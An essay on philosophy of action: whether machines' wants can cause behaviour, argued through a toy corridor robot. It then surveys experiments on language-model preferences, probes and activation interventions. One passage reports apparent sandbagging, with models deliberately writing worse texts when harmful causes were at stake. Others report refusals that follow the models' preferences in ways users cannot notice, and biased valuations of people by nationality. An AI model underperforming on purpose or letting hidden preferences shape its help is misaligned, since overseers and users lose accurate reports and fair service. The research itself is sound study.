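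But the argument doesn't show that computers can't want things, because a running program is a physical process. The 6 in the register is a physical state of the memory that physically affects the motors. A machine built from logic circuits can contain states that are not the conclusions of any argument, just as a brain can. The program as an abstract object does want nothing, but it doesn't move anything either. Robin Hill, writing in Communications of the ACM, asks whether an act of will could be an executing process, and answers that it then wouldn't be a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, because a Turing machine defines actions without performing them. That seems correct, but the robot is a physical machine that does perform its actions.

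McShea suggests that a want is a large "field" in the brain, which surrounds the processes that produce thought and behaviour and steers them while leaving them some freedom. He allows that in a computer one thing could contain another virtually, so standard machines might simulate behaviour driven by wants, although he suspects that physical containment works better and may need new hardware. The robot's register steers a real robot down a real corridor, and steering behaviour is what wants are supposed to do. That is one reply to the objection that a simulated want is no more a want than a simulated storm is wet.

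### Borrowed goals

Someone had to put the 6 in the register, so perhaps the want belongs to that person. Hill denies that the Go program AlphaGo wants to win, because people program such goals in advance. She thinks the machine's apparent will is the result of a will that came before it. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) makes a similar point about a Mars rover, which doesn't decide whether or how it explores.

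It helps to ask what happens when the two wants differ. Suppose a user wants the robot in cell 6 but types 0 by mistake. The robot goes to cell 0. Anyone who thought that the only want involved was the user's would predict the wrong end of the corridor. The user may also change her mind over lunch, and the robot will carry on towards the number she typed. Her want explains how the number got into the register, but from then on the number does the steering. People get wants from outside too, from their parents or from advertising, and we don't conclude that the wants belong to the advertisers. (Whether installed goals reduce responsibility is another matter.)

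*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) presents a deeper version of the objection. Living things continually rebuild themselves and can die, so some outcomes are good or bad for them. The paper argues that real motivation comes from this precariousness, and that machines have only purposes imposed from outside.

The corridor robot has nothing at stake, which is probably one reason "want" sounds too grand for it. But human wants don't always serve survival. A football fan's want for her team to win doesn't help keep her alive, and a hunger striker's wants may kill him. Jaeger and colleagues could reply that only a creature with something at stake could have developed such wants, but this is again a claim about where wants come from.

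They also hold that algorithms can't solve problems that their rules don't already contain, explicitly or implicitly. This is hard to maintain now that language-model agents have succeeded at day-long software tasks, unless "implicitly" covers anything a trained model turns out to be able to do.

### Wanting and feeling

On the pleasure-based theory of desire, wanting tea means being disposed to feel pleased when one seems to have tea and displeased when one seems not to. The philosopher Galen Strawson defended this theory partly by imagining creatures that can't act at all but feel pleasure or displeasure at how things turn out. They seem to want the things that would please them. If he is right, a machine without feelings has no wants.

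A common answer is that pleasure is normally an effect of getting what one wants, so it can't also be the want. Some evidence from neuroscience supports this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites findings that rats without a working reward system still enjoy tastes, and that some drugs cause pleasure without acting through that system. So pleasure seems to be separate from the system that Schroeder and others think drives action. This makes it harder to treat wanting and feeling as one state, though it doesn't prove that wanting never needs feeling.

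Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add that someone could act from duty without any pleasure, and that if advanced aliens arrived, we could know they had desires while being unsure whether they were conscious. *Desire* (Pettit 1998) describes the familiar account on which beliefs and desires together produce action, and notes that it identifies desire by the job it does, not by any particular feeling. Even on the pleasure-based theory, machines might turn out to have wants, because, as Altehenger and colleagues point out, nobody has settled which physical or functional properties feelings depend on.

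Strawson's creatures suggest that the ordinary word "want" covers more than states that help select actions. Feeling may also matter a lot to whether frustrating a want harms the one who has it. The philosopher Chris Heathwood distinguishes being disposed to get something from being genuinely attracted to it, and thinks that only genuine attraction counts towards how well a life goes. A man with a strange urge to turn on every radio he sees may be no better off for doing so, but the urge still makes him do it, whether or not he enjoys it. Someone who prefers to keep the word "want" for felt states can call the robot's 6 something else and still ask whether it affects where the robot goes.

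## How a want can be a cause in a deterministic machine

An engineer could easily check whether the 6 in the register affects where the robot goes. But in the late 1950s and early 1960s, many philosophers denied that wants cause actions, in people or in anything else. Sandis (2015), in *One Fell Swoop*, traces this view through a series of short red books by philosophers influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein. These philosophers wanted to keep explanations of human action separate from natural science. They held that explaining why someone acted makes the action intelligible but doesn't report what caused it.

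Their best-known argument was that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, as when we can describe a spark without mentioning the explosion it causes. But we can't say what a want to raise one's arm is without mentioning arm-raising, so the link between the want and the action seems to be one of meaning rather than cause.

Donald Davidson replied in 1963 that links of meaning hold between descriptions, and that we can describe any cause in terms of its effect. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by definition, but something still caused the fire. Similarly, we can describe the contents of the robot's register as "the goal of being in cell 6" or as a certain voltage on a wire. A voltmeter would detect that voltage even if the motors were unplugged and the robot never moved.

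Davidson also had a positive argument for treating wants as causes. A man who poisons Charles may want to save him pain and also want him out of the way. Either want would make the poisoning intelligible, but the man may have acted on only one. Davidson thought the want the man acted on must be the one that caused the poisoning, because nobody had offered another account of what it means to act because of a want. Similarly, if the robot had a spare register that also held 6 but that the program never read, both registers would fit the move to the right, but only the one the program read would explain it.

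Anthony Kenny raised a different doubt in *Fourth Lecture. Determinism and Mind*. He pointed out that a speaker chooses each word voluntarily, although no event of wanting occurs between one word and the next. He concluded that "because he wanted to" mainly tells us that certain other causes, such as constraint, were absent. This is a good objection to picturing a want as a series of inner pushes, but causes don't have to be events. A bridge may collapse because of a structural defect it has had for years. Similarly, the robot's register holds 6 throughout the run, while the processor's clock starts each step.

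Sandis thinks Davidson was right about the logical argument but treated the red books as more alike than they were. R. S. Peters, for example, denied that an agent's reasons are causes but accepted causal explanations that cite motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the causal theory as possibly the most widely accepted account of intentional action today.

None of this older opposition supports the claim that a want has effects only if its owner could have acted otherwise. The argument from meaning would apply just as well if determinism were false. Kenny himself held that people can do things because they want to even if physical laws determine their movements, and he thought determinism was no reason to deny that a computer uses language.

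### Causation by the wrong route

Davidson later found a problem for his own theory. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His want and his belief caused this, but he didn't let go intentionally. Davidson despaired of spelling out how a want must cause an action for the action to be intentional.

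In a similar case, which *Action* (2005) credits to Roderick Chisholm, a nephew hopes to get a fortune by killing his uncle. The thought upsets him so much while he is driving that he runs over and kills a pedestrian, who is his uncle.

Such cases show that some effects of a want are not actions. They don't show that wants have no effects, since the climber's want clearly had one.

The right route is easier to describe in a program. The corridor robot's program reads the number in the register, uses it to compare the possible moves, and sends the best one to the motors. If the program crashed and the voltage that stores the 6 leaked into the motor circuit and drove the wheels to the right, the robot would still roll to cell 6 because the register holds 6. But this would be a wrong route, because the number would not have helped to select a move.

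We could detect the fault by varying the circumstances. With 0 in the register there would be no voltage to leak, so the faulty robot would stay where it was instead of going left like the working robot. In cell 6 it would keep pushing against the wall instead of stopping.

This is close to the approach of the philosopher Joshua Shepherd, who requires a motivational state to represent an outcome and be able to play a "non-deviant" part in producing it. The chapter *Non-deviant Causation* explains non-deviance as the normal production of behaviour, given the agent's plan, across a whole set of circumstances.

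Di Nucci argues in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* that we should stop trying to repair causal theories of action and explain action in terms of control instead. That may be good advice for people, since nobody can trace every step from a person's want to the movement of their hand. The makers of a language model can't trace those steps in the model either, but the designer of the corridor robot can trace them in the robot.

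*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a test for which effects of its action an AI system intended. In the simplest version, an agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent once the same outcome was guaranteed under it. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys his neighbour's car in the process. He would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still want to start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

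The robot shows the same pattern. In cell 3 with 6 in the register, moving right leaves a distance of 2, and staying put leaves 3. Suppose a conveyor belt would carry the robot to cell 4 if it stayed put, and the program took this into account. Staying put would then also leave a distance of 2, so getting closer to cell 6 was intended. Suppose instead that the wheels squeak when the robot moves right, and someone made them squeak when it stayed put too. Staying put would still leave a distance of 3, so the squeak was a side effect.

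Ward and colleagues judge intentions by the agent's own beliefs, which handles the nephew's case because he didn't know that the pedestrian was his uncle. The climber's case is harder because he knew exactly what loosening his grip would do. The definition covers what an agent chooses, so it excludes the climber only if we have already established that he didn't choose to let go.

### "Me" and "physics"

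Even if a want can cause an action in principle, it can seem that physics alone causes everything a deterministic machine does. In *Thou Art Physics* (2008), Yudkowsky attributes this impression to people imagining "me" and "physics" as competing causes of the future. On that view, if physics completely determines the future, "me" has no effect on it.

A person is part of the physical world, so it is a mistake to draw the person and physics as separate causes. Nobody asks whether a hand picked up a cup or whether the fingers, thumb and palm did, because we can see that they are parts of the hand. We can't see how atoms make up a decision. Yudkowsky thinks this is why, when a brain scanner detects activity during a choice, people find it plausible that the brain chose and the person didn't.

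The corridor robot's code and its register both help cause its moves. One of the code's instructions is to read the register, so the same code sends the robot right from cell 3 when the register holds 6 and left when it holds 0. People usually explain what a machine does by its code instead of its wants. One reader of the essay imagined a sentient computer program and expected people to deny it free will because we can find the code behind everything it does.

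Yudkowsky goes further and claims that choice and control require determinism, at least in the parts of the world that someone controls. If the connection between the register and the wheels were completely random, the 6 would have no effect on where the robot went. He seems right that complete randomness would rule out control, but control doesn't require strict determinism. If each of the robot's moves had a one-in-ten chance of failing, it would still reach cell 6, after an average of about 3.3 moves instead of 3.

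Some readers complained that the essay doesn't settle whether anyone has free will. That is fair, but whether wants have effects is a separate question. The essay has a more serious gap on that question, because being part of a physical system doesn't make something a cause of what the system does. The robot's paint, for example, is part of the robot but doesn't cause its behavior.

### The exclusion argument

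The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed the best-known argument for thinking that mental states might be like the paint. To apply it to the robot, suppose that a single wire stores the goal. The program reads any voltage above 2.5 V as 6 and any lower voltage as 0. The actual voltage is 5.01 V, and the robot is in cell 3. The argument then runs:

1. Reading 6 depends on the physical state of the wire but is distinct from being at 5.01 V, since 4.98 V would also read as 6.
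2. The 5.01 V, together with the rest of the robot's physical state, suffices for the move to the right.
3. If a physical state suffices for an effect, no distinct state that depends on it causes that effect.
4. So reading 6 doesn't cause the move to the right.

Philosophers say that the want in premise 1 "supervenes" on the physical state, which means that the want can't differ unless something physical differs. Premise 2 applies the widely accepted idea that every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Premise 3 is the exclusion principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* gives a broader version, in which an event can't have more than one sufficient cause.

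One familiar kind of exception is a case where two members of a firing squad hit the victim at the same moment. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, doubt that it applies here. We can ask what would have happened if only one soldier had fired, but with this program the wire can't stay at 5.01 V without the register reading 6, so we can't ask what would have happened in that case.

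Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't show that machines' wants have no effects. Kim aimed it at people who hold that mental states depend on physical states without being identical to them. Anyone who says that the robot's want is a physical state of the wire can reject premise 1, and then no separate physical cause competes with the want. The argument also doesn't rule out earlier causes, so the engineer who typed the 6 and the register can both belong to one chain of causes.

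Popular writers often combine this argument with a 1983 study by Benjamin Libet and colleagues, which found that preparatory brain activity began before people were aware of an intention to move. List replies in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* that people can still abort the movement after this activity has started, so the activity is probably not what makes the difference to whether they move. The study also concerns the timing of a conscious experience, but a want, as defined here, doesn't have to be conscious. The unconscious preparation could itself include a want.

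### Wants as difference-makers

List and Menzies reject premise 3. They think a cause must make a difference to its effect, and that a sufficient condition may fail to do so because it is too specific. They use an example from Stephen Yablo, in which a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things sees a crimson target and pecks. The target's crimson color was sufficient for the peck, but the pigeon would also have pecked at a scarlet target, so its redness made the difference.

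A difference-making cause has to satisfy two counterfactuals:

- If the cause were present in similar circumstances, the effect would be present.
- If the cause were absent, the effect would be absent.

Suppose that any dose of a drug from 150 mg upwards cures a disease, and that a patient recovers after taking exactly 150 mg. "More than 50 mg" fails the first condition, since 100 mg would not have cured him. "Exactly 150 mg" fails the second, since 200 mg would have. "At least 150 mg" passes both. The corridor robot works in the same way:

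| Possible cause of going right from cell 3 | If present, would the robot go right? | If absent, would it do something else? |
|---|---|---|
| The wire is at exactly 5.01 V | yes | no, at 4.98 V it would still go right |
| The wire is above 0.5 V | no, at 1 V it would go left | yes |
| The register reads 6 | yes | yes, it would go left |

Reading 6 meets both conditions, so the want is a cause of the move even though the exact voltage was sufficient for it. List and Menzies also conclude that in such cases the want excludes the exact voltage as a cause, which is the reverse of what Kim's principle implies.

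The want doesn't always pass the test. If someone connected a lamp that lit only at exactly 5.01 V, the exact voltage would be the difference-maker for the lamp, and reading 6 would not. Both levels occasionally pass, but List and Menzies prove that this happens only when the effect would disappear if the higher-level state had come about in a slightly different physical way. For example, an intention to dial a phone number might also make someone's hand shake. A slightly different pattern of neural activity might have produced the same call without the shaking.

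Research on monkeys suggests that brains have a similar structure. Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech recorded neurons in an area that encodes plans to reach for things, and predicted with 67.5% accuracy which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The signals were average firing rates, and many different patterns of individual firing give the same average. List and Menzies conclude that the monkey's intention caused the reach, not the exact pattern of firing, just as with the register and the voltage.

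### Interventions

Counterfactuals can mislead if we reason backwards from an effect to its cause, and List and Menzies rule out such reasoning. Suppose the robot has an indicator light that comes on whenever the register reads 6. Reasoning backwards, we would say that if the light had been off, the register wouldn't have read 6, and so the robot wouldn't have gone right. That would wrongly make the light a cause of the movement.

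The philosopher James Woodward's account of causation explains why. According to Woodward (2007), one factor causes another if an intervention on the first would change the second. An intervention is a change that doesn't reach the effect by some other path. If an engineer unscrews the bulb, the robot's movement doesn't change. If she writes 0 into the register, the robot goes left. But if she kicks the robot while typing, she can't tell whether the register or the kick affected its movement.

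List connects this with the philosopher John Campbell's notion of a control variable, a quantity that systematically changes an outcome when we change it. Campbell thinks that psychological states are control variables for human actions and that nothing at the physical level is. It is usually easier to influence people by giving them information or incentives than by interfering with their neurons.

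Taken literally, the second half of Campbell's claim is false of the corridor robot. The voltage is a physical quantity, and moving it across 2.5 V changes the robot's direction. "Above 2.5 V" is a physical description that meets both of List and Menzies' conditions, because in this robot it picks out exactly the same cases as "reads 6". We could say that the want is the state of being above 2.5 V. A language model or a brain probably has no such simple threshold for each of its wants, so a description in terms of goals is much more useful there, but only because the physical description would have to be more complicated.

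### Why the test doesn't need free will

The test does not require indeterminism. List and Menzies restrict their account to deterministic causation for simplicity. Ward and colleagues treat an agent's policy as a deterministic function of its inputs, and add any randomness as one more input. We can learn that the robot would have gone left with 0 in its register just by looking up another row in the fourteen-row table of its states. That row is correct even if the register never holds 0.

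The test asks what the robot would have done if its want had been different. It doesn't ask whether the robot could have gone left while everything about it, including the 6, stayed the same. Suppose we grant that it couldn't. Its want still made the difference between right and left, so the robot is a counterexample to the claim that a want has effects only if its owner could have acted otherwise. (List makes causal control of this kind one of his conditions for free will, but a system can pass this condition and fail the others.)

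The most promising defence of that claim overlooks what the want contributes. The defence was that a want is supposed to settle which of several things happens, and that a deterministic machine leaves nothing to settle. But the cell number and the program alone don't determine whether the machine moves right or left from cell 3. The contents of the register settle that, and they can do so reliably because the machine is deterministic.

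### Where the reply is weak

List and Menzies' result depends on which alternatives count as similar to the actual situation. They assume that if the target hadn't been crimson, it would have been some other shade of red. Weslake, in *Difference-making, Closure, and Exclusion*, objects that nothing in the story supports this assumption. He adds that our judgement about the pigeon stays the same even if we stipulate that the target would otherwise have been, say, blue.

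The robot has the same problem. If its power supply is a little unsteady, then without exactly 5.01 V the wire would probably have been at 4.98 V or 5.03 V, and the robot would still have gone right. But if the circuit can only produce 0 V or 5.01 V, the wire would have been at 0 V and the robot would have gone left, so the exact voltage meets both conditions too. It seems odd that the power supply should determine whether the voltage is a cause, when the program uses the register in the same way in both robots.

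Weslake solves this by accepting both causes. He thinks that a physical state sufficient for an effect is one of its causes, and that we prefer to cite the target's red color as the cause of the pigeon's pecking only because it explains the pecking better. This avoids an awkward consequence of List and Menzies' account, that some events have causes but no physical causes.

For the question about wants, it doesn't matter much who is right. Reading 6 passes the test with either power supply, and the exclusion principle is false on Weslake's view too. Beebee is also confident that some defence of this kind works, and thinks Woodward's is the most likely to.

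Kim would not have accepted any of these defences. He thought that mental causation requires more than dependence, because a real cause generates or produces its effect. List and Menzies reply that nobody has explained what production is. If it only means being reliably sufficient, then taking contraceptive pills produces a man's failure to become pregnant.

It is hard to define production in a way that excludes the robot's want but keeps the voltage, though this reply leaves Kim's followers free to try, and many people do have a strong sense that some causes push and others don't. If production means supplying the energy for the movement, then the battery produces it, and the 5.01 V on the register's wire only helps direct the battery's current. By that standard, a light switch doesn't cause a light to go on. If directing the current is enough, then the state that reads as 6 directs it too.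 Kim's followers could still insist that only the exact voltage directs the current, but then they are relying on the exclusion principle again. And to predict or redirect a machine, we need to know what its behavior depends on, whether or not that dependence amounts to production.

The simple test can also miss a cause that has a backup, a limitation List and Menzies acknowledge by setting such cases aside. Suppose an engineer adds a backup table that sends the robot to cell 6 whenever the register doesn't read 6. If someone then writes 0 into the register, the robot still goes right, so the second condition fails even though the register was directing the robot before the change. The engineer can discover this by disconnecting the table and repeating the test. Anyone who intervenes on a trained model has to allow for possible backups without knowing in advance where they are.

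## Experiments on whether language models' preferences drive what they do

Since a language model has no labelled register like the corridor robot's, researchers usually begin by asking the model what it prefers. They can then try to show that they can read out a preference, that it predicts what the model does elsewhere, or that it causes what the model does. Showing the first two doesn't establish the third, since the robot's indicator light shows its goal and predicts its moves without causing any of them.

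### Rankings from paired choices

The usual method comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, who described it in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They ask a model which of two outcomes it prefers, repeat this for many pairs, and fit a utility model to the answers. Their utility model gives each outcome *i* an average utility μᵢ and a spread σᵢ, as if the outcome's appeal varied a little from one question to the next. The probability that the model picks *i* over *j* is

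P(*i* over *j*) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes both have a spread of 1 and their averages differ by 1, the model should pick the better one about 76% of the time. A program searches for the averages and spreads that make the observed answers most likely. If a model preferred pandas to elephants, elephants to rhinos and rhinos to pandas, no set of utilities would fit its answers well.

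Mazeika and colleagues found that current models' answers are highly coherent, and that coherence is greater in larger models. They concluded that value systems emerge in these models. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval* adds that the models' preferences have properties associated with goal-directed decision-making.

However, a model can rank outcomes coherently without the ranking motivating what it does. Suppose an engineer fits the corridor robot with a screen and a separate chip that answers questions about which cell the robot prefers, always naming the higher number. The answers would be coherent, but if the register held 0, the robot would still go left, because the motors don't depend on the chip. Similarly, a language model has learned from a lot of text by people who rank outcomes, so it could produce a consistent ranking when asked and make no use of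 it otherwise.

### Offering models what they prefer

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. They used seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, but not the strongest available. Each model ranked outcomes in four domains: saving people of various religions, saving people of various countries, saving animals of various species, and enacting various policies. On pairs of outcomes not used to fit the rankings, the rankings predicted an average of 94.4% of the models' answers across the 28 combinations of model and domain, and 88.9% in the worst combination.

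Most of the rankings were unsurprising, with elephants above cockroaches and more lives above fewer. But the models also valued people from sub-Saharan African countries well above people from Western European ones, which their developers presumably didn't intend. If preferences like this one affected the models' work, that would matter a lot.

The models then wrote persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Zhou and Ackerman told each model that it was in a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its text won. For each comparison, the model wrote two texts for the same assignment, one with an outcome from the top third of its own ranking at stake and the other with an outcome from the bottom third. A panel of three other language models compared the texts in each of the 8,400 pairs, in both orders,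 and picked the better one without being told what was at stake. The win rates exclude ties, which made up more than half of the total.

The texts written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. No combination of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Zhou and Ackerman also tried three other changes to the prompt, and all of these had effects:

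| Change to the prompt | Comparisons won | 95% interval | Text features that moved in the direction judges favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% | 52.5% |
| Added plea for maximum effort | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% | 88.1% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% | 66.1% |
| Harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% | 40.7% |

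The plea for effort worked in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. It led to longer texts with rarer words and to essays with deeper arguments, so the judges were reacting to real differences in the writing.

These comparisons rule out several simple explanations of the null result. The models had room to improve, because the plea beat the baseline, while the preferred outcomes won only 48.6% of comparisons against it. The outcomes don't seem to have been too close in value, since larger differences in utility didn't reliably produce more wins. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 people did no better than a competition with nothing at stake. The result was much the same when Zhou and Ackerman let the models reason before writing their essays.

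One remaining concern is that the experiment changes what depends on the essay, not the ranking itself. A model that thought the competition was fictional would have no reason to try harder for the pandas. A reader raised this concern under *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, Ackerman's post about the study. Ackerman replied that harmful outcomes in the same kind of prompt did change the writing, and that the models expressed belief in the scenario much more often than suspicion in their written reasoning. The reply is reasonable, although a model might react to a mention of bioweapons without believing that anyone will build them.

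One could also object that the quality of people's work doesn't always vary with how much they care about the result. A surgeon may care more about one patient than another and operate equally well on both, because she also wants to do every operation properly. The same may be true of the models, since the prompts told them to focus solely on the assignment, and developers train models to follow such instructions. But the comparison is limited. It would be strange for a surgeon to operate better when the hospital director told her to try hard but not when a thousand lives depended on it.

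Ackerman suggests that, without evidence to the contrary, we should assume these models don't have desires. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that the rankings from paired choices don't work as wants that govern how well these seven models write. The plea for effort may have worked because the models want to do what the user asks, in which case they have wants that the paired choices didn't reveal.

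### What the harmful causes might show

In the harmful condition, winning would fund a cause such as research into bioweapons that target particular ethnic groups. Some models refused to write anything. Even after Zhou and Ackerman removed the refusals, the remaining texts were worse than those written with no outcome at stake. They describe this as apparent sandbagging, meaning that a model deliberately performs below its ability. If that is right, the models represented an outcome and wrote worse texts to prevent it, as a want would lead them to do.

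A more mundane explanation is that mentioning bioweapons may partly trigger the model's training to refuse harmful requests, making the text shorter or more guarded whether or not this prevents anything. Researchers could separate the two explanations by reversing the condition, so that the sponsor funds the bioweapons unless the model's text wins. A model that wanted to prevent the outcome should then write better than usual, whereas a partly triggered refusal should still make the writing worse.

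The harmful causes also didn't come from the models' own rankings, so their effect doesn't show that the rankings matter. There is one hint that very low rankings might matter. In the comparisons with the largest differences in utility, texts for preferred outcomes won 57.3% of the time. Ackerman attributes this to models writing worse for policies they ranked very low, since texts for highly ranked policies did no better than texts written with no outcome attached.

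### What preferences predict

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found clearer effects when they looked at advice. They had five frontier models compare 72 possible recipients of donations, and then tested the models in separate conversations. When a simulated user asked which of two recipients to give to, the advice followed the model's preferences almost perfectly, with rank correlations between .94 and .98. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two orderings were identical.)

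This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are similar questions, and the user acknowledged that the decision was subjective. A model could answer both from the same ranking without using that ranking for anything else. Still, giving advice is a behavior, and a real user might act on the advice.

The refusals are stronger evidence, because nobody had asked the models to rank recipients by refusing. All five models declined to give donation advice more often when the choice involved recipients they liked less, with correlations from .57 to .83. Three of the models also changed their explanations, calling donating a personal decision in 51–61% of refusals for the least-preferred recipients and 96–99% for the most-preferred ones. A user could not notice the pattern from a single conversation.

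The effects mostly disappeared when the models had to perform a task. Slama and colleagues gave them yes/no questions about short passages and told them correct answers would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred (in one, accuracy rose from 88.9% to 89.5%), one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no relationship. On harder tasks that required tools, including cybersecurity challenges, no model showed a significant difference, although the experiment was too small to detect a weak effect.

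Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may overwhelm their other preferences when a user needs a task done, or that the preferences may be shallow associations from the training data. They kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so neither explanation covers what a model would do after thinking about its preferences at length. They also point out that their results are correlations and don't establish that the preferences cause anything.

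Preferences between tasks may differ from preferences between distant outcomes. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate how motivated they were to do various tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100. Coding tasks tended to score high, and counting to a billion scored low. In separate sessions, the models had to pick one of two tasks and do it, and they tended to pick the one they had rated higher. The ratings also correlated with the quality of the work (.33 to .41).

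A reader cited this study against Ackerman, who answered that a model's rating of a task may be a prediction of how well it will do. That would explain the correlation with quality without any appeal to motivation. Nahum and colleagues also intervened by telling a model that a task was futile. The model then rated the task lower, avoided it if it had a choice, and did worse work if it didn't. Encouraging messages raised the ratings but had uneven effects on the work. However, a discouraging message could lower the rating and the quality by separate routes, so the rating may not reflect a state that affects the work.

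Predictions from stated preferences can also fail when money is at stake. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' choices in the last round of several games with predictions fitted only to their answers to questions. The predictions were off, most consistently about how much money the model would get for itself. Poor planning can't explain the mismatch, because a last round has no later moves to plan for.

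### An agent in a grid

Preferences about pandas or donations are hard to compare with an agent's moment-to-moment actions. A maze makes the comparison easier because researchers can compute the best move at every step. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B move one cell at a time through grids of up to 15 by 15 cells.

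The model made more mistakes in larger and more crowded grids, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, a tendency from training was competing with the goal in the prompt.

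Next, the researchers trained a small network, called a probe, to work out what was in each cell of the grid from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. The decoded maps were blurry but usually placed the model and the goal within a cell or two of their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the model's mistaken moves would have been correct if the decoded map had been accurate. Many of the mistakes therefore look like those of an agent with a goal and a poor map, rather than an agent without a goal.

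Probing recovers the model's map of the grid and shows that the map fits the model's moves, but not that it causes them. When Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with ones from a grid where the goal or the model was somewhere else, the moves changed only if they replaced them in all of the model's layers (its successive stages of computation) at once, and only at certain positions in the text. Replacing them in a single layer, at the positions where the probe could read the map, didn't change the moves, possibly because the other layers still held the original information, much like the robot's backup table.

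Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, used the same model to ask how well an agent's moves fit its own beliefs and preferences. They ran it 200 times through one 9-by-9 grid with a key, a locked door and a goal, which gave 3,194 decisions. A probe estimated the probability *q*(*s*) that the model assigned to being in each state *s*, where a state includes its position and whether it has the key. They also worked backwards from the model's choices to a value *g*(*s*), which measures how much it seemed to prefer each state. If *T*(*s*, *a*) is the state that follows when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the belief-action gap is

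*R* = max over *a*′ of E[*g*(*T*(*s*, *a*′))] − E[*g*(*T*(*s*, *a*))].

E is the average over states, weighted by *q*. The first term is the expected value of the best available action, given what the agent believes, and the second is the expected value of the action it took. For example, suppose the corridor robot values each cell at its number, and its sensors make it 80% confident that it is in cell 3 and 20% confident that it is in cell 5. Going right has an expected value of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 4.4, and going left has an expected value of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.4. If the robot goes left, the gap is 2. If it goes right, the gap is 0, even if it is wrong about its location.

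When Okcu and colleagues made the model act immediately, the average gap was 0.467. When it wrote out its reasoning first, the gap was 0.268. Reasoning seems to have brought the model's actions closer to its preferences. The improvement didn't come from a clearer idea of where the model was, because the decoded beliefs became vaguer.

The size of the improvement is less certain. Okcu and colleagues inferred the values from the same kind of choices they used to measure the gap, and fitted them separately before and after reasoning. The values fitted before reasoning predicted 29.2% of new choices among four moves, while those fitted afterwards predicted 45.2%. Part of the fall in the gap may therefore come from better estimates of the model's preferences, not closer agreement between its preferences and its actions.

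They found that changing the reasoning text had large effects on the model's moves. In one test, they combined the prompt from one decision with reasoning from another that had ended in a different move, then made the model act. It gave the move from the transplanted reasoning a probability of 60–67%, and the move that belonged with the prompt 13–17%. In another test, they added one sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. This changed its choice in every case where it had been less than 70% sure of its eventual move, and in 62.5% of cases where it had been at least 95% sure. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases.

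Editing the activations did much less. Adding a pattern associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random pattern of the same size. Replacing all the activations over the last twelve or so pieces of reasoning text with those from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8% of cases. A probe could read from the same activations how decided the model was, but that is different from which move it favoured, so it isn't very surprising that the edits failed to control the move. Okcu and colleagues conclude only that the edits they tried were ineffective, not that the model makes no use of the information.

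The reasoning text is clearly a cause of what the agent does. It is an internal state of the agent in the same sense as the robot's register, since the program feeds it back to the model before each move. However, transplanted reasoning also contains claims about where the agent and the walls are, so it may redirect the agent by changing its beliefs rather than its wants.

### Changing a preference inside a model

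The most direct evidence that a model's preference causes its choices comes from Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They gave the open-weight models Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks and had them choose one from each pair to complete. From these choices they fitted a utility for each task, using much the same method as Mazeika and colleagues. They then trained a linear probe, *w* · *x* + *b*, to predict the utility from the model's activations *x*. The weights *w* define a direction in the space of possible activations, which they call the preference vector.

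On tasks that the probe hadn't seen, its predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at .87 for Gemma and .94 for Qwen. The probe could have achieved this by recognising kinds of task that the model tends to like, so the researchers also checked whether the probe's scores changed when the model's preferences did. When they told the model that it adored cheese, the scores of tasks about cheese rose along with the model's tendency to choose them. When they told Gemma to play an evil character, harmful tasks scored higher than harmless ones, the reverse of the usual order. A probe trained on a separate model that encodes only the content of the text didn't show this reversal.

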